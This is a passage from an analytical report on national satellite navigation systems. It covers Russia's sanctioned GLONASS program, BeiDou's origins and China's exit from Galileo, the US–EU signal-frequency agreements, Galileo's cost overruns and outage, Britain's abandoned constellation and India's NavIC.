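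Western governments imposed those sanctions in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They restricted the supply of electronics that can withstand radiation in orbit. The manufacturer had planned to launch two GLONASS-K satellites and then move to a more advanced model, GLONASS-K2, but it decided to build nine more of the older model instead, according to GPS World's *Sanctions Delay Russia's GLONASS-K2 Program*. The first K2, once planned for 2020, launched in August 2023, and a second followed in March 2025.

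Russia responded with a program to replace the foreign parts, but its deadline has kept moving. In 2016 Testoyedov expected to be mass-producing K2 satellites from largely Russian components before 2020, though he called a completely Russian satellite "a hard task", according to Space Daily's *Import Substitution* (2016). In February 2021 the head of Roscosmos promised President Putin to remove all foreign parts from GLONASS satellites by 2025. UrduPoint's *Russia's Glonass Satellites To Get Rid Of Foreign Components By 2026* reports that Testoyedov promised all-Russian K2 satellites from 2026. In GPS World's *Tough Times for Russian Navigation System*, he gives 2030 as the target for the whole satellite industry.

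Russia has also launched far fewer satellites than planned. In 2012 Russian documents scheduled 22 GLONASS-K satellites for launch by 2020, but Russia launched only two in those years. Sanctions explain only part of the shortfall. *Russia's Space Program After 2024* (2024), from the American think tank FPRI, also cites shortages of workers and a limited budget spread over too many projects.

By May 2024, 15 of the 26 satellites in orbit had outlived their seven-year warranties, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Satellite Constellation Deteriorates, Increasing Dependency on China*. It reported that Russia would need to replace 22 satellites by 2030 and had no spares left in orbit. The constellation had kept its size largely because old satellites continued to work past their warranties.

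The pace has picked up a little since then. Russia launched two GLONASS satellites in 2025 and three in 2026, on 24 August, 18 September and 7 November, according to Podvig's *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk* (2026) and his later posts *Launch of a Glonass satellite* and *Glonass satellite in orbit*. It has launched nine since the start of 2021, or about one and a half a year. A constellation of 24 needs 2.4 launched a year even if every new satellite lasts ten years, so Russia is still using up the margin provided by its older satellites.

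The shortage of parts also affects accuracy, although the published figures are hard to compare. Roscosmos expects accuracy to improve from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027, according to Interfax's *Роскосмос анонсировал повышение точности системы ГЛОНАСС* (2026). In GPS World, a Roscosmos official had already claimed 1.32 metres for the civilian signals. That figure probably covers only the error in the satellites' signals, while the larger ones describe the error in a user's position. Testoyedov wants 30 to 50 centimetres, partly so that aircraft can land at airfields without ground equipment, and says that sanctions on components are an obstacle.

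Russia has turned to China to replace Western components. In 2024 the former cosmonaut Fyodor Yurchikhin said that Russia could build more navigation satellites only with Chinese electronics. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the same shift across the Russian arms industry, which went from depending on Western components to depending on other foreign suppliers. China may be less likely than the United States to cut Russia off, so the change has some value. But if a state buys essential parts for its duplicate system abroad, the seller can stop it from replacing worn-out satellites.

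Russia is also working to integrate GLONASS with BeiDou, China's navigation system. Eurasia Daily Monitor describes this as a way to keep the Russian army and transport network supplied with navigation signals if GLONASS fails or the United States cuts off GPS. Part of Russia's backup would then depend on satellites that China controls.

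## 1993 to 2026: BeiDou, and China's time inside Galileo

A Chinese scientist proposed a national satellite navigation system in 1983, but popular accounts trace BeiDou to a later humiliation by the United States. In some, the United States jammed the GPS of a Chinese cargo ship in 1993, and in others it cut off GPS to Chinese missiles in 1996. The public evidence for both claims is thin. China's time in Galileo, the European project it joined in 2003, is better documented. China was a partner while it built BeiDou at home, until Europe excluded it from the body that would own Galileo.

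### The ship and the missiles

In the summer of 1993 the US government received intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. American pressure kept the ship out of Middle Eastern ports, and it spent 24 days in international waters. A Saudi and American team eventually inspected the cargo and found none, but Washington refused to apologize. China also claimed that someone had jammed the ship's GPS, leaving it unable to navigate. Chen treats American jamming as fact in *After 30 years, China’s BeiDou is a GPS rival*. The claim is plausible, since a nearby warship could have jammed one ship's receiver, but it seems to rest on China's word alone.

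The missile story dates from 1996, when China fired three missiles into the sea near the port of Keelung during a crisis over Taiwan. Years later, an unnamed retired senior officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, told a Hong Kong newspaper that the first missile hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third" (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*).

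Later accounts differ on what happened. *China’s Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson 2017), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports a retired general's account that the PLA blamed an "unexpected disruption" to GPS. The South China Morning Post's *Was China’s military modernisation driven by its ‘humiliation’ in 1996?* mentions only "suggestions" that the American military caused it on purpose. *Satellite Supremacy* (Liu 2020), by a Taiwanese student of the Chinese military, says the missiles missed their targets. That is different from the army losing track of them, since a missile can still land where it should after the army loses track of it.

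Selective Availability could not target one region, so the United States would have had to jam GPS locally. It may have had the means, since it had sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, but the only published evidence that it jammed GPS is a retired officer's recollection and claims by anonymous military sources.

The idea for BeiDou predates both incidents. According to eoPortal, a reference site on satellites, the scientist Chen Fangyun proposed a regional system using two satellites in 1983, and engineers tested the concept in 1989 with two communications satellites already in orbit. Wilson reports that the PLA had regarded its dependence on foreign navigation signals as a weakness since at least the mid-1980s. eoPortal dates the official start of BeiDou to 1993, while Wilson and Chen date it to 1994. The *Yinhe* affair could therefore have helped win approval for the program,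 but the missile crisis came too late to do so.

In BeiDou's early years, the main obstacles were that GPS was free and money was short. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes leaders who saw no reason to pay for a replacement. China's human spaceflight program had priority for funding, and BeiDou could move to prototypes only after officials diverted money from other programs. Its supporters included Chen, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and a PLA officer, Bu Qingjun, who lobbied top leaders and built coalitions to get it approved.

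The incidents probably mattered more for what came next. A government that believed the United States had already cut it off would think exclusion more likely and spend more to protect against it. The retired general said the PLA decided in 1996 to build a global system, whatever the cost. *Navigating the World* (Andrews, 2021) quotes an analyst, Namrata Goswami, who also dates a 25-year plan to that year. But the satellites China launched next served only China and its surroundings, and according to Pollpeter and colleagues, the leadership came to support a global system in the 2000s, when it could afford one.

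### From two satellites to 35

BeiDou-1 was a cheap way to find a position. It needed two satellites, where GPS needs four, and both were in geostationary orbit, fixed above the equator. A control station in China sent a signal through the satellites, the user's device replied, and the station used the delays to calculate the device's distance from each satellite. Those two distances narrowed the position to a circle. The station then used a map of ground heights to find the point in China where the circle met the surface, and sent that position to the device.

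China launched two of these satellites in 2000 and a third in 2003, and the system entered service that year with an accuracy of about 20 metres. Users could also send one another messages of up to 120 characters. But the design had serious military drawbacks. A soldier had to transmit to learn his own position, which could give it away, and the service would fail if an enemy destroyed the control station. The station was also designed to handle only about 800,000 users.

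BeiDou-2 works like GPS, with receivers that pick up signals but don't send any. According to Liu, work on it began in 2004 and regional service started in late 2012. Liu counts 16 satellites, while Andrews counts 14, perhaps because some had stopped working. Of Liu's 16, six were geostationary, six were in inclined geosynchronous orbits, which match the Earth's rotation but swing north and south of the equator, and four were in medium Earth orbit, where GPS satellites fly. This arrangement concentrated the satellites over the Asia-Pacific region and gave users there an accuracy of about 10 metres with far fewer satellites than global service requires.

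China then added satellites in medium orbits to extend the service worldwide. Pollpeter and colleagues describe a plan for 25 satellites in medium orbits, five in geostationary orbits and five in inclined ones. China launched the last BeiDou-3 satellite on 23 June 2020. An analyst quoted by Andrews said 35 BeiDou satellites were in operation, more than in any other system.

Claims that BeiDou is more accurate than GPS need care. Goswami gives an error of 0.41 metres for BeiDou and 0.5 for GPS, but these figures are for the satellites' signals, and users' positions are less precise. China promised users accuracy better than 10 metres worldwide. Inside China, a network of more than 2,000 ground stations broadcasts corrections that can reduce the error to centimetres.

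Wilson reports that China spent $2.57 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.4 to $8.0 billion by 2020. Goswami's total of about $9 billion matches the low end of Wilson's combined figures. If these figures are right, about a quarter of the money bought regional service covering Taiwan and the western Pacific, where China would be most likely to fight the United States, and the rest extended coverage to the whole world. China could have stopped in 2012 if it had only wanted a backup for a war near home.

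Pollpeter and colleagues found no sign that China had built its constellation more cheaply than other countries. They put the service life of a BeiDou satellite at eight years, compared with 12 for the newest GPS satellites of the time, so China would have to replace four or five a year to keep 35 working.

### Partner in Galileo

China was already operating its own system when it joined Galileo, which the European Union was developing partly to end its reliance on GPS. The two sides signed an agreement in Beijing on 30 October 2003, published in full in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007). They recognized the "advanced state" of China's navigation work, "notably the Beidou programme", promised to promote adequate radio frequencies for both systems, and placed no limit on China's national program. According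 to Matias's *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, the United States objected to the partnership because satellite navigation has military uses.

The agreement gave China narrow rights. The parties left Galileo's security features and critical controls to a separate agreement, along with any Chinese access to the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal planned for emergency services, security forces and armed forces. A joint steering committee would normally meet once a year to oversee the cooperation. It could change the list of sectors covered but had no authority over Galileo itself. The agreement also did not affect European rules on the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body then managing development, or on any successor, so the European side could later change how the project was governed without breaking a promise to China.

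The agreement may never have taken legal effect. In August 2007 the British government listed it as not in force, and the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)*, gives no date of entry into force. Even so, the National Remote Sensing Center, a Chinese state body, joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*, and three Chinese experts began work in its Brussels office the following April.

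China pledged €200 million, about 6% of Galileo's estimated cost of €3.5 billion, with €70 million for development and €130 million for deployment. The development money included a €5 million entrance fee, according to FlightGlobal. The Center gave the development work to a state-owned holding company, China Galileo Industries. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that China would spend almost all of the €200 million at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on its own navigation industry. Only the €5 million went into the Joint Undertaking, as a deposit, so China had little to lose if the partnership failed. It is unclear how much of the rest China ever spent.

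In July 2005 the European transport commissioner, Jacques Barrot, was still urging China to take a full part, according to Space Daily's *China Urged To Take Full Part In Europe's Galileo Space Project* (2005). But the Joint Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006, and the shareholdings of China and Israel, which had also paid €5 million, would expire with it. Galileo's new owner, the Supervisory Authority, excluded governments outside Europe, in part because it would manage the encrypted signal. In June 2006 the EU's transport ministers discussed what role to give China. "We cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority", a European official told SpaceNews, adding that the ministers seemed to agree on this. Officials expected to refund the deposits, less expenses.

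By then China had told European governments that it would expand BeiDou into a global system called Compass, with 24 satellites in medium orbit. This worried Rainer Grohe, who headed the Joint Undertaking and had Chinese nationals on his staff in Brussels. Chinese officials assured him that Compass would not affect China's role in Galileo, because Compass was military and Galileo was commercial. Li Yuanzheng, a member of China's legislature, said that China's demand for navigation was large enough to support both.

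Several observers blamed Europe for the turn to Compass. Eric Hagt, an analyst at an American think tank, said in the Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University, said that China had not felt it was an equal partner, but also that it had no great need to join Galileo and that Europe had forced it to understand this. Liu goes further, writing that China started its own system because Europe excluded it. His own dates contradict this, since he has BeiDou-2 starting in 2004, the year China joined the Joint Undertaking.

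China's purchases in Europe also suggest that it was preparing for a global system before it lost its place in Galileo. By mid-2006 it had ordered 18 to 20 rubidium atomic clocks from Temex, the Swiss company that was building the clocks for Galileo. Temex's chief executive, Pascal Rochet, guessed that China was planning about 21 satellites in medium orbit, based on the radiation levels the clocks would have to withstand. The Swiss authorities approved the sale because no embargo covered the technology. Temex could not export Galileo's more precise hydrogen clocks without approval from the European Space Agency, which owned them.

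The clocks China bought were about three times less accurate than Galileo's rubidium clocks, but China needed them. Its first BeiDou-2 satellite reportedly carried only Chinese clocks and had trouble keeping time. Later satellites used Chinese clocks as the main timekeepers and Swiss ones as backups, according to Pollpeter and colleagues.

Exclusion from Galileo probably made China develop BeiDou faster, but it did not make China a rival. The Chinese government seems to have wanted Galileo for commercial use and never to have planned for its armed forces to rely on it. Full membership would hardly have changed that unless it included control of the encrypted signal, and perhaps not even then. China's national program gave Europeans another reason not to trust China with Galileo's secrets.

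### The frequency dispute

China planned to put Compass's encrypted signal on the same frequencies as Galileo's Public Regulated Service, and perhaps on those of the American military signal too. Two signals can share a frequency in peacetime without necessarily disrupting each other. In a war, an army may want to jam its enemy's navigation signal while still using its own, but it cannot do this if both are on the same frequency.

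Europe had recently lost the same argument with the United States. France had wanted to place Galileo's encrypted signal on top of the American military one, so that the United States could not jam Galileo without also jamming GPS. The United States objected strongly and offered technical help with Galileo. Europe moved its signal, accepting that the United States could jam Galileo and still use GPS. With Compass, China left Europe unable to jam the Chinese signal without also jamming Galileo's.

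The threat was also commercial. The companies negotiating to run Galileo thought they would need €600 million a year in revenue and expected about €120 million of it to come from European governments using the encrypted signal. Military customers would have less reason to buy a service whose frequencies China shared. Some European officials suspected that China was using the dispute to win access to the encrypted signal, and Hagt wondered whether it was "payback".

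China held its position at talks in Pasadena, California, in December 2008, according to *Galileo and the Chinese*, an opinion piece in The Space Review. With the overlap, European troops could still navigate by Galileo's encrypted signal, but they would lose the ability to jam Compass in places where they needed Galileo. The piece therefore goes too far in arguing that the overlap would make the signal nearly useless for military purposes unless China gave permission. The European Commission worried that, without technical agreements, the two systems might interfere badly enough to make both unusable.

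By March 2009 China had still not responded to the EU's suggested engineering changes. Jing Guifei, a Chinese participant at a conference in Munich that month, said his side hoped to reach an agreement before its next launch but could not wait for one. Shen thought Europe would have to offer compensation, and that if the frequency had unique military advantages, China should not trade it at all. The 2003 agreement was little help to Europe because it was not in force and required only "friendly consultations" in a dispute over its terms.

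Galileo fell behind schedule while China moved ahead with Compass. Gongling Sun, the European representative of a Chinese satellite maker, shrugged when asked about the partnership and said, "We were invited, and then we were uninvited", according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

### Who uses BeiDou

BeiDou had few users for its first decade. In 2010 GPS still held 95% of China's receiver market, and by 2012 BeiDou had 120,000 users, 15% of the number its designers had allowed for. Chinese-made receivers cost more than imported ones and worked less well. China's power stations, banks and transport networks relied on GPS. Even the PLA's border patrols, which used BeiDou for messages and rough positions, apparently switched to GPS when they needed precision. After the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008, the Chinese press praised BeiDou mainly for its text messages.

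Adoption of BeiDou rose after China made it easier for manufacturers to support the system. In 2013 China published the technical details needed to build receivers, and by about 2015 the American chipmaker Qualcomm had added BeiDou to chips that already used GPS and GLONASS. Chinese firms received tax breaks, cheap state loans and preference in government purchasing. A Chinese industry association put BeiDou's share of the domestic market at close to 20% in 2015.

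The China Satellite Navigation Office, the state body that runs BeiDou, said that 70% of mobile phones in China used the system by late 2020. As with Galileo and GLONASS, this presumably means that the phones can receive its signals, usually along with those of GPS. The office also counted 6.2 million taxis, buses and trucks using BeiDou, but Andrews gives more than 6.5 million commercial vehicles for the end of 2019, so neither number is very reliable.

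China also uses BeiDou to supervise road freight. Liu describes terminals that connect more than six million vehicles to a national platform that monitors road haulage. The South China Morning Post reported the suicide of a truck driver who had received a heavy police fine after BeiDou failed. Like Russia's GLONASS mandates, this supervision gives the system users who did not choose it.

China's navigation industry association reported output of 173.5 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2015 and forecast 400 billion ($58 billion) for 2020. These totals cover all navigation products and services in China, most of which still relied on GPS in 2015. Goswami estimated that BeiDou would return $59 billion in 2019, but that is so close to the association's forecast that it probably measures the sector's sales rather than any return on the satellites. The basic signal is free, so the state earns nothing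 directly when a phone uses it.

Chinese state media claimed that BeiDou had users in more than 120 countries and regions by the end of 2020, but a few imported phones could be enough for a country to count. Pakistan's adoption is more significant, because its armed forces were the first outside China to use the system. Thailand has said that it will integrate BeiDou into its public sector. China has offered subsidies and donated equipment to developing countries, and planned up to 1,000 ground stations in Southeast Asia. Blaine Curcio, a space industry consultant quoted by Andrews, doesn't think BeiDou's technical advantages are large enough to make foreign users switch, and expects China to sell it in a package with other services.

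Iran may be the latest military user of BeiDou. In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported that Iran was guiding missiles and drones with a version of BeiDou that could not be jammed. RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an American expert on satellite navigation, who replied that the United States could do much to interfere with BeiDou. If Iran does use BeiDou, jamming GPS alone will no longer deny it satellite navigation, but the United States can jam BeiDou too. Taiwan already has equipment that can jam both, according to Liu.

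GPS and BeiDou are both vulnerable to jamming, so a second constellation does not help when a jammer covers both. In December 2025 powerful jamming blacked out the two systems together in Nanjing, a city of nearly 10 million people, and paralysed food delivery, ride-hailing and drone control, according to the South China Morning Post's *Targeted jamming incident blinds GPS and BeiDou in east China's Nanjing* (2025).

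China has also prepared for this. *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis* (Goward, 2023) describes an upgraded network of powerful low-frequency radio beacons that covers the country and reaches 1,000 miles out to sea, and fibre-optic lines that distribute precise time. Goward is president of the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups, so he has a reason to praise them. But ground beacons are much harder to jam than satellites, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the Earth, and China can run the beacons without any satellites.

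## 1999 to 2026: Galileo, Britain's abandoned copy and India's regional one

The European Union's reasons for duplicating GPS are less obvious than Russia's or China's, since most of its members belonged to NATO and anyone in Europe could use the open GPS signal for free. Yet in February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, which eventually cost about three times its first budget. When Britain left the EU and lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal, it planned its own duplicate, then dropped the idea. India built a smaller regional system, but few of the satellites still work as intended.

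### Wanting a share of control

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) argued for the system mostly on grounds of control. European aircraft and ships would soon depend on satellite navigation for safety, and the only two systems, GPS and GLONASS, belonged to foreign governments. The Commission worried that the owners might change the service or charge heavily for it, and that Europe could not build an alternative quickly if they did. It also wanted European firms to compete in a worldwide market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

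The Commission first looked for a joint system, which would probably have been cheaper. It wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a part in design and operation, and a full role in control. The United States offered technical cooperation but refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Russia offered something close to full partnership in a new civil system based on GLONASS, which was then running short of satellites. The Commission recommended an independent European system that would work alongside GPS and be open to partners such as Russia.

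American officials found it hard to believe that Europe was building Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, an analysis for a Washington think tank, put the likelihood of the United States shutting off GPS for Europe at "nil". Many Americans therefore suspected that Europe really wanted a commercial advantage or some hold over American military operations. French President Jacques Chirac added to the suspicion by warning that without Galileo Europe would become an "American vassal".

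Lewis is probably right about a complete shutdown, but Europeans had other grounds for concern. In 1999 the United States was still deliberately degrading the open GPS signal for all civilians. The Pentagon also refused to guarantee GPS service to anyone except itself and certain allied forces, according to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*. Europe also wanted more than insurance. In *Why Europe needs Galileo*, the European Space Agency (ESA), which developed Galileo with the Commission, compared the decision to the earlier ones to build Airbus aircraft and the Ariane rocket.

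Galileo may have improved GPS before any Galileo satellite was launched. In 1996 the United States promised to stop degrading the open GPS signal by 2006. It stopped in May 2000, and Lewis attributes the early date partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo. American officials feared that the practice gave other countries a reason to build their own systems, but the Europeans were already designing theirs by the time it ended.

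### The Pentagon's letter

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to the EU's defence ministers. He objected that Galileo's encrypted signal would overlap the M-code, a new military GPS signal, so American forces could not jam one without jamming the other.

Lewis writes that the Americans also thought Europe was wasting scarce funds on something the United States already provided. The 1999 war in Kosovo had shown them how weak many European armed forces were.

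Wolfowitz asked the defence ministers to pass on his concerns before the EU's transport ministers met on 7 December, according to Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). At that meeting six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo's development (Dombey, Financial Times, 2001). Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, blamed American pressure. But governments also disagreed about military use of the system and how much private firms should pay, so the letter was at most one cause of the deadlock. The ministers approved the development phase in March 2002, 15 months later than planned.

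In a reply reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission said that no country owned the frequencies and that international rules allowed Galileo to share them if it did not interfere with GPS. It said encryption would keep enemies from using the government signal, and denied that the signal was "military or even quasi-military". But in an annex it warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. American officials could reasonably have seen the annex as more candid than the denial.

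The annex did contain a concrete grievance. An American company refused to sell European manufacturers the processors that decode encrypted signals. It would sell them only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price, and the Pentagon said it could not intervene in industrial policy.

### Moving the signal

The United States first argued that a modernized GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, and then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. By 2003 it had accepted that it could not stop the Europeans and had begun to negotiate over compatibility. The two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The EU published the text in 2011 as *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex).

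An annex sets out the signals in the band both systems share, centred on 1575.42 MHz. The new signals concentrate their power in two peaks, one on each side of the centre. The designers choose how far the peaks lie from the centre and how wide they are.

| Signal | Distance of each peak from the centre (MHz) | Distance from the peak to where its power first falls to zero (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Open signal of Galileo and future GPS satellites | 1.023 | 1.023 |
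| GPS military signal (M-code) | 10.23 | 5.115 |
| Galileo's encrypted government signal | 15.345 | 2.5575 |

The M-code's power therefore falls to zero at 10.23 + 5.115 = 15.345 MHz from the centre, which is where Galileo's encrypted signal is strongest. The open signals are close to the centre, well inside the M-code's two peaks. An army can jam the middle and outer edges of the band without affecting most of the M-code's power. The M-code and the encrypted signal still overlap slightly at their edges, but little of the M-code's power lies there.

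In return for Europe moving its encrypted signal, the United States agreed to adopt the open signal favoured by Galileo's designers on future GPS satellites. Lewis thought this made the European design the de facto international standard. The change also let receiver makers combine the two systems more easily. Before the signing, a European official told reporters that a user "would not even realize" if one system shut down for security reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement*.

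Europe gave up some freedom in exchange. If either side wants to change its signals, it must notify the other, which then has three months to raise concerns about security or interference. Any concern leads to consultations, in which the two sides check the change against classified criteria. The promise to keep the two systems from interfering with each other does not apply locally in areas of military operations. These terms bind both sides equally, but the United States was much more likely to be fighting a war in which it wanted to jam signals. The US Department of State's summary, *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004), stressed that Galileo would not harm American and NATO "navigation warfare capabilities".

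The two sides had not settled what would happen if an enemy used Galileo. According to a press report carried by DefenceTalk, an unnamed European delegate said that at a London conference later that year, the Europeans said they would not turn off or jam their satellites' signals even if someone used them in a war with the United States. The Americans reportedly replied that they would try "reversible action" first and "irreversible action" if necessary.

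After 2004 Galileo could protect Europe from American decisions about GPS as a whole, such as a fee or a return to degraded accuracy, but it could not guarantee European forces a signal where the United States was determined to jam one. Most allies could tolerate this, since their troops would probably be fighting on the American side and using the M-code themselves.

### Three times the budget

In 1999 the Commission estimated that Galileo would cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. It admitted that a system competing with a free signal would need public money, but hoped private investors would cover much of the cost. By 2007 the estimate was two thirds higher than in 2000, and taxpayers were to pay all of it. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) compares the 2000 and 2007 budgets.

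| Phase | Estimate in 2000 (€ million) | Estimate in 2007 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 80 | 80 |
| Development and validation | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Deployment | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Total | 3,330 | 5,580 |
| Paid by taxpayers | 1,800 | 5,580 |

Under the original plan, private firms would pay at least two thirds of Galileo's deployment cost, then operate the system and recover their money by selling services. An EU-commissioned study by PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast about $13 billion in revenue by 2020, according to Lewis. In 2005 the two groups bidding for the contract proposed to merge, which ended the competition. National governments then blocked the talks from July to December while they argued over who would belong to the merged group and where Galileo's control centres would go. A former European commissioner had to mediate.

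Negotiations finally began in January 2006 and stalled a year later. The auditors called the partnership "inadequately prepared and conceived", and blamed the Commission for failing to lead the program and member states for intervening on behalf of their own industries. Better preparation would not have removed the commercial problem, because investors would still have had to earn their money by selling navigation in competition with GPS, which was free to users.

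Under international rules, Europe also had a fixed deadline of 13 February 2006 to have a Galileo satellite transmitting on its reserved frequencies, or it would lose its claim to them. It launched an experimental satellite on 28 December 2005, less than seven weeks before the deadline.

After 2007 the EU paid for everything, and the estimates kept rising. According to GPS Daily's *European Satellite Project Over Budget, 13 Years Late* (2016), France's national auditors put the cost of Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe, at $14.2 billion in 2016, against an original $5 billion. IRSEM (2025), a French defence research institute, gives about €13 billion by 2020 and also calls this three times the original budget. It credits the European auditors, but the figure is so close to the French auditors' that it probably comes from them. If so, it includes EGNOS,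 and Galileo alone cost somewhat less.

Later spending is harder to isolate. The EU spent €7 billion on satellite navigation from 2014 to 2020, according to the European Commission's *The EU budget enables an independent space and navigation policy for Europe*. The €14.6 billion budget for 2021 to 2027 covers the whole EU space program, including Earth observation, and the regulation that set up the program reserves about €9 billion for Galileo and EGNOS together. The €18 billion that press reports sometimes attribute to Galileo is a figure European auditors published in 2021 for Galileo and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program, combined.

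The EU planned to start operating Galileo in 2008, but the first services began in December 2016. The European auditors put the delay at eight years, and the French auditors put it at 13 because they expected the full system only in 2021.

The Commission has justified the cost by citing large benefits to the European economy, but its estimates vary widely. IRSEM cites a Commission forecast of up to €90 billion over twenty years, while the Commission's own budget page gives €166 billion in revenue from added-value services by 2029. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* reports that the auditors reviewed the Commission's methods in 2021 and concluded that nobody knew the actual benefits, and that the Commission might have overstated or understated them.

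### An outage that few people noticed

In July 2019 Galileo stopped providing usable positions for about a week. The satellites kept transmitting, but a fault in the ground equipment that calculates their time and orbits left them broadcasting outdated data. Only the search and rescue service, which picks up distress signals from emergency beacons, kept working. The failure lasted far longer than GLONASS's half day of false positions in 2014, but it caused little disruption because nearly every device that used Galileo also used GPS.

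The Commission had promised in 1999 that the two systems would back each other up. In this case GPS was the backup, which was both reassuring and awkward for Europe. A GPS outage would test Galileo's value as insurance. By the Commission's count, more than 2.5 billion Galileo-enabled devices were in use by 2021 and could have switched to Galileo in such an outage.

Galileo also depended on other countries to reach orbit. Russian Soyuz rockets launched many of its satellites until 2022, when Russia withdrew its launch team after invading Ukraine. Europe's own Ariane 5 was about to retire and its successor was late, so the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four satellites in 2024. France and West Germany had also relied on American rockets to launch their Symphonie satellites half a century earlier, but the US forbade commercial use of Symphonie and did not do so with Galileo. Galileo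 returned to a European rocket on 17 December 2025, when an Ariane 6 launched two more satellites.

Those two were still being tested in orbit at the end of 2025, according to EUSPA's *Annual accounts of the European Union Agency for the Space Programme 2025*. That year the agency also declared operational a free service that lets receivers check that a navigation message came from a Galileo satellite. It calls this the first such service open to everyone worldwide. The check makes it harder to fool a receiver with false data, but does not protect against jamming, which drowns out the signal.

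### Britain on the outside

Britain was one of the governments that opposed paying for Galileo's development in 2001, but it later became one of the system's main builders. Surrey Satellite Technology, of Guildford, supplied the navigation equipment for 34 of the satellites. However, EU rules that Britain had helped to write as a member close the encrypted signal to non-members unless they sign special agreements, and restrict who may make its security equipment.

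In 2018, with Brexit approaching, the European Commission applied its Galileo rules for non-EU countries to Britain. It decided to move a backup security centre from southern England to Spain, and British firms could no longer win new contracts for sensitive work. Britain said it had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo and threatened to ask for £1 billion back. In August the government set aside £92 million to study a British satellite constellation, which officials expected to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion. At the end of November Prime Minister Theresa May ruled out relying on Galileo for defence and said Britain would build its own system.

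The exclusion was narrower than this response suggested. Anyone in Britain could still use Galileo's open signals, and British forces kept their access to the American military GPS signal. They lost a second encrypted source, which would matter mainly if the GPS signal failed or the United States withdrew it. The effect on civil aviation was more immediate. In June 2021 British airfields could no longer use EGNOS to guide landings in poor visibility. Aircraft could still receive the signal, but Britain no longer had the agreement under which the operator vouched for its safety.

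The government cancelled the constellation in September 2020 and started a cheaper program to look at other ways of providing navigation and timing from space. That July it had agreed to invest $500 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite operator, and some supporters of the purchase hoped its satellites might eventually provide navigation. But OneWeb had designed them to carry internet traffic, and they had no navigation payload.

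Since then British policy has moved towards ground-based backups. A government plan of October 2023 included a new office to coordinate navigation and timing, and proposed a network of powerful low-frequency radio beacons like China's. Under the insurance calculation, this is close to the best choice for a country that considers exclusion from GPS unlikely.

### India's seven satellites

Indian accounts often trace the country's navigation system to the Kargil war of 1999, when Indian troops fought to remove Pakistani forces from mountain positions in Kashmir. India is said to have asked the United States for GPS data on the area and been refused. The open GPS signal was free to everyone in 1999, including both armies, so the United States may have refused access to the more accurate military signal, or to maps and coordinates of the Pakistani positions. Neither refusal would have cut India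 off from GPS.

The timing also suggests that Kargil was only one of several reasons. India approved its own system in 2006, seven years after the war and six years after the United States had stopped degrading the open signal. In the meantime, it had joined Galileo as a foreign partner, as China had done.

India chose a regional design. The system, now called NavIC, has three geostationary satellites and four in inclined geosynchronous orbits, which cover India and about 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders. The government approved a budget of 14.2 billion rupees, roughly $300 million at the time, which was less than a tenth of Galileo's estimated cost in 2000. India launched the seven satellites between July 2013 and April 2016.

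All three atomic clocks on the first satellite soon stopped working, and then clocks on others failed too. India had bought them from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. India launched a replacement satellite in August 2017, but the rocket's protective cover failed to open and trapped it inside. Another replacement reached orbit in 2018. The first satellite of a new generation, which carried an Indian-made clock, followed in May 2023. The second, launched in January 2025, got stuck in the wrong orbit after a valve failed.

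In July 2025 India's government told parliament that only four NavIC satellites were providing positions. NavIC needs all four to provide a fix without outside information such as the user's altitude, and by the spring of 2026 two of them had been in orbit for ten years or more. Four other satellites could still broadcast messages but were no use for navigation.

India has been increasing the number of devices that can use NavIC. Since 2019 it has required new commercial passenger vehicles to carry trackers that can receive the system's signals, much as Russia did with GLONASS, and some phone chips now support NavIC too. The trackers also use GPS, so a NavIC failure would mainly affect the Indian armed forces.

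## 2012 to 2026: SPFS and other routes around SWIFT

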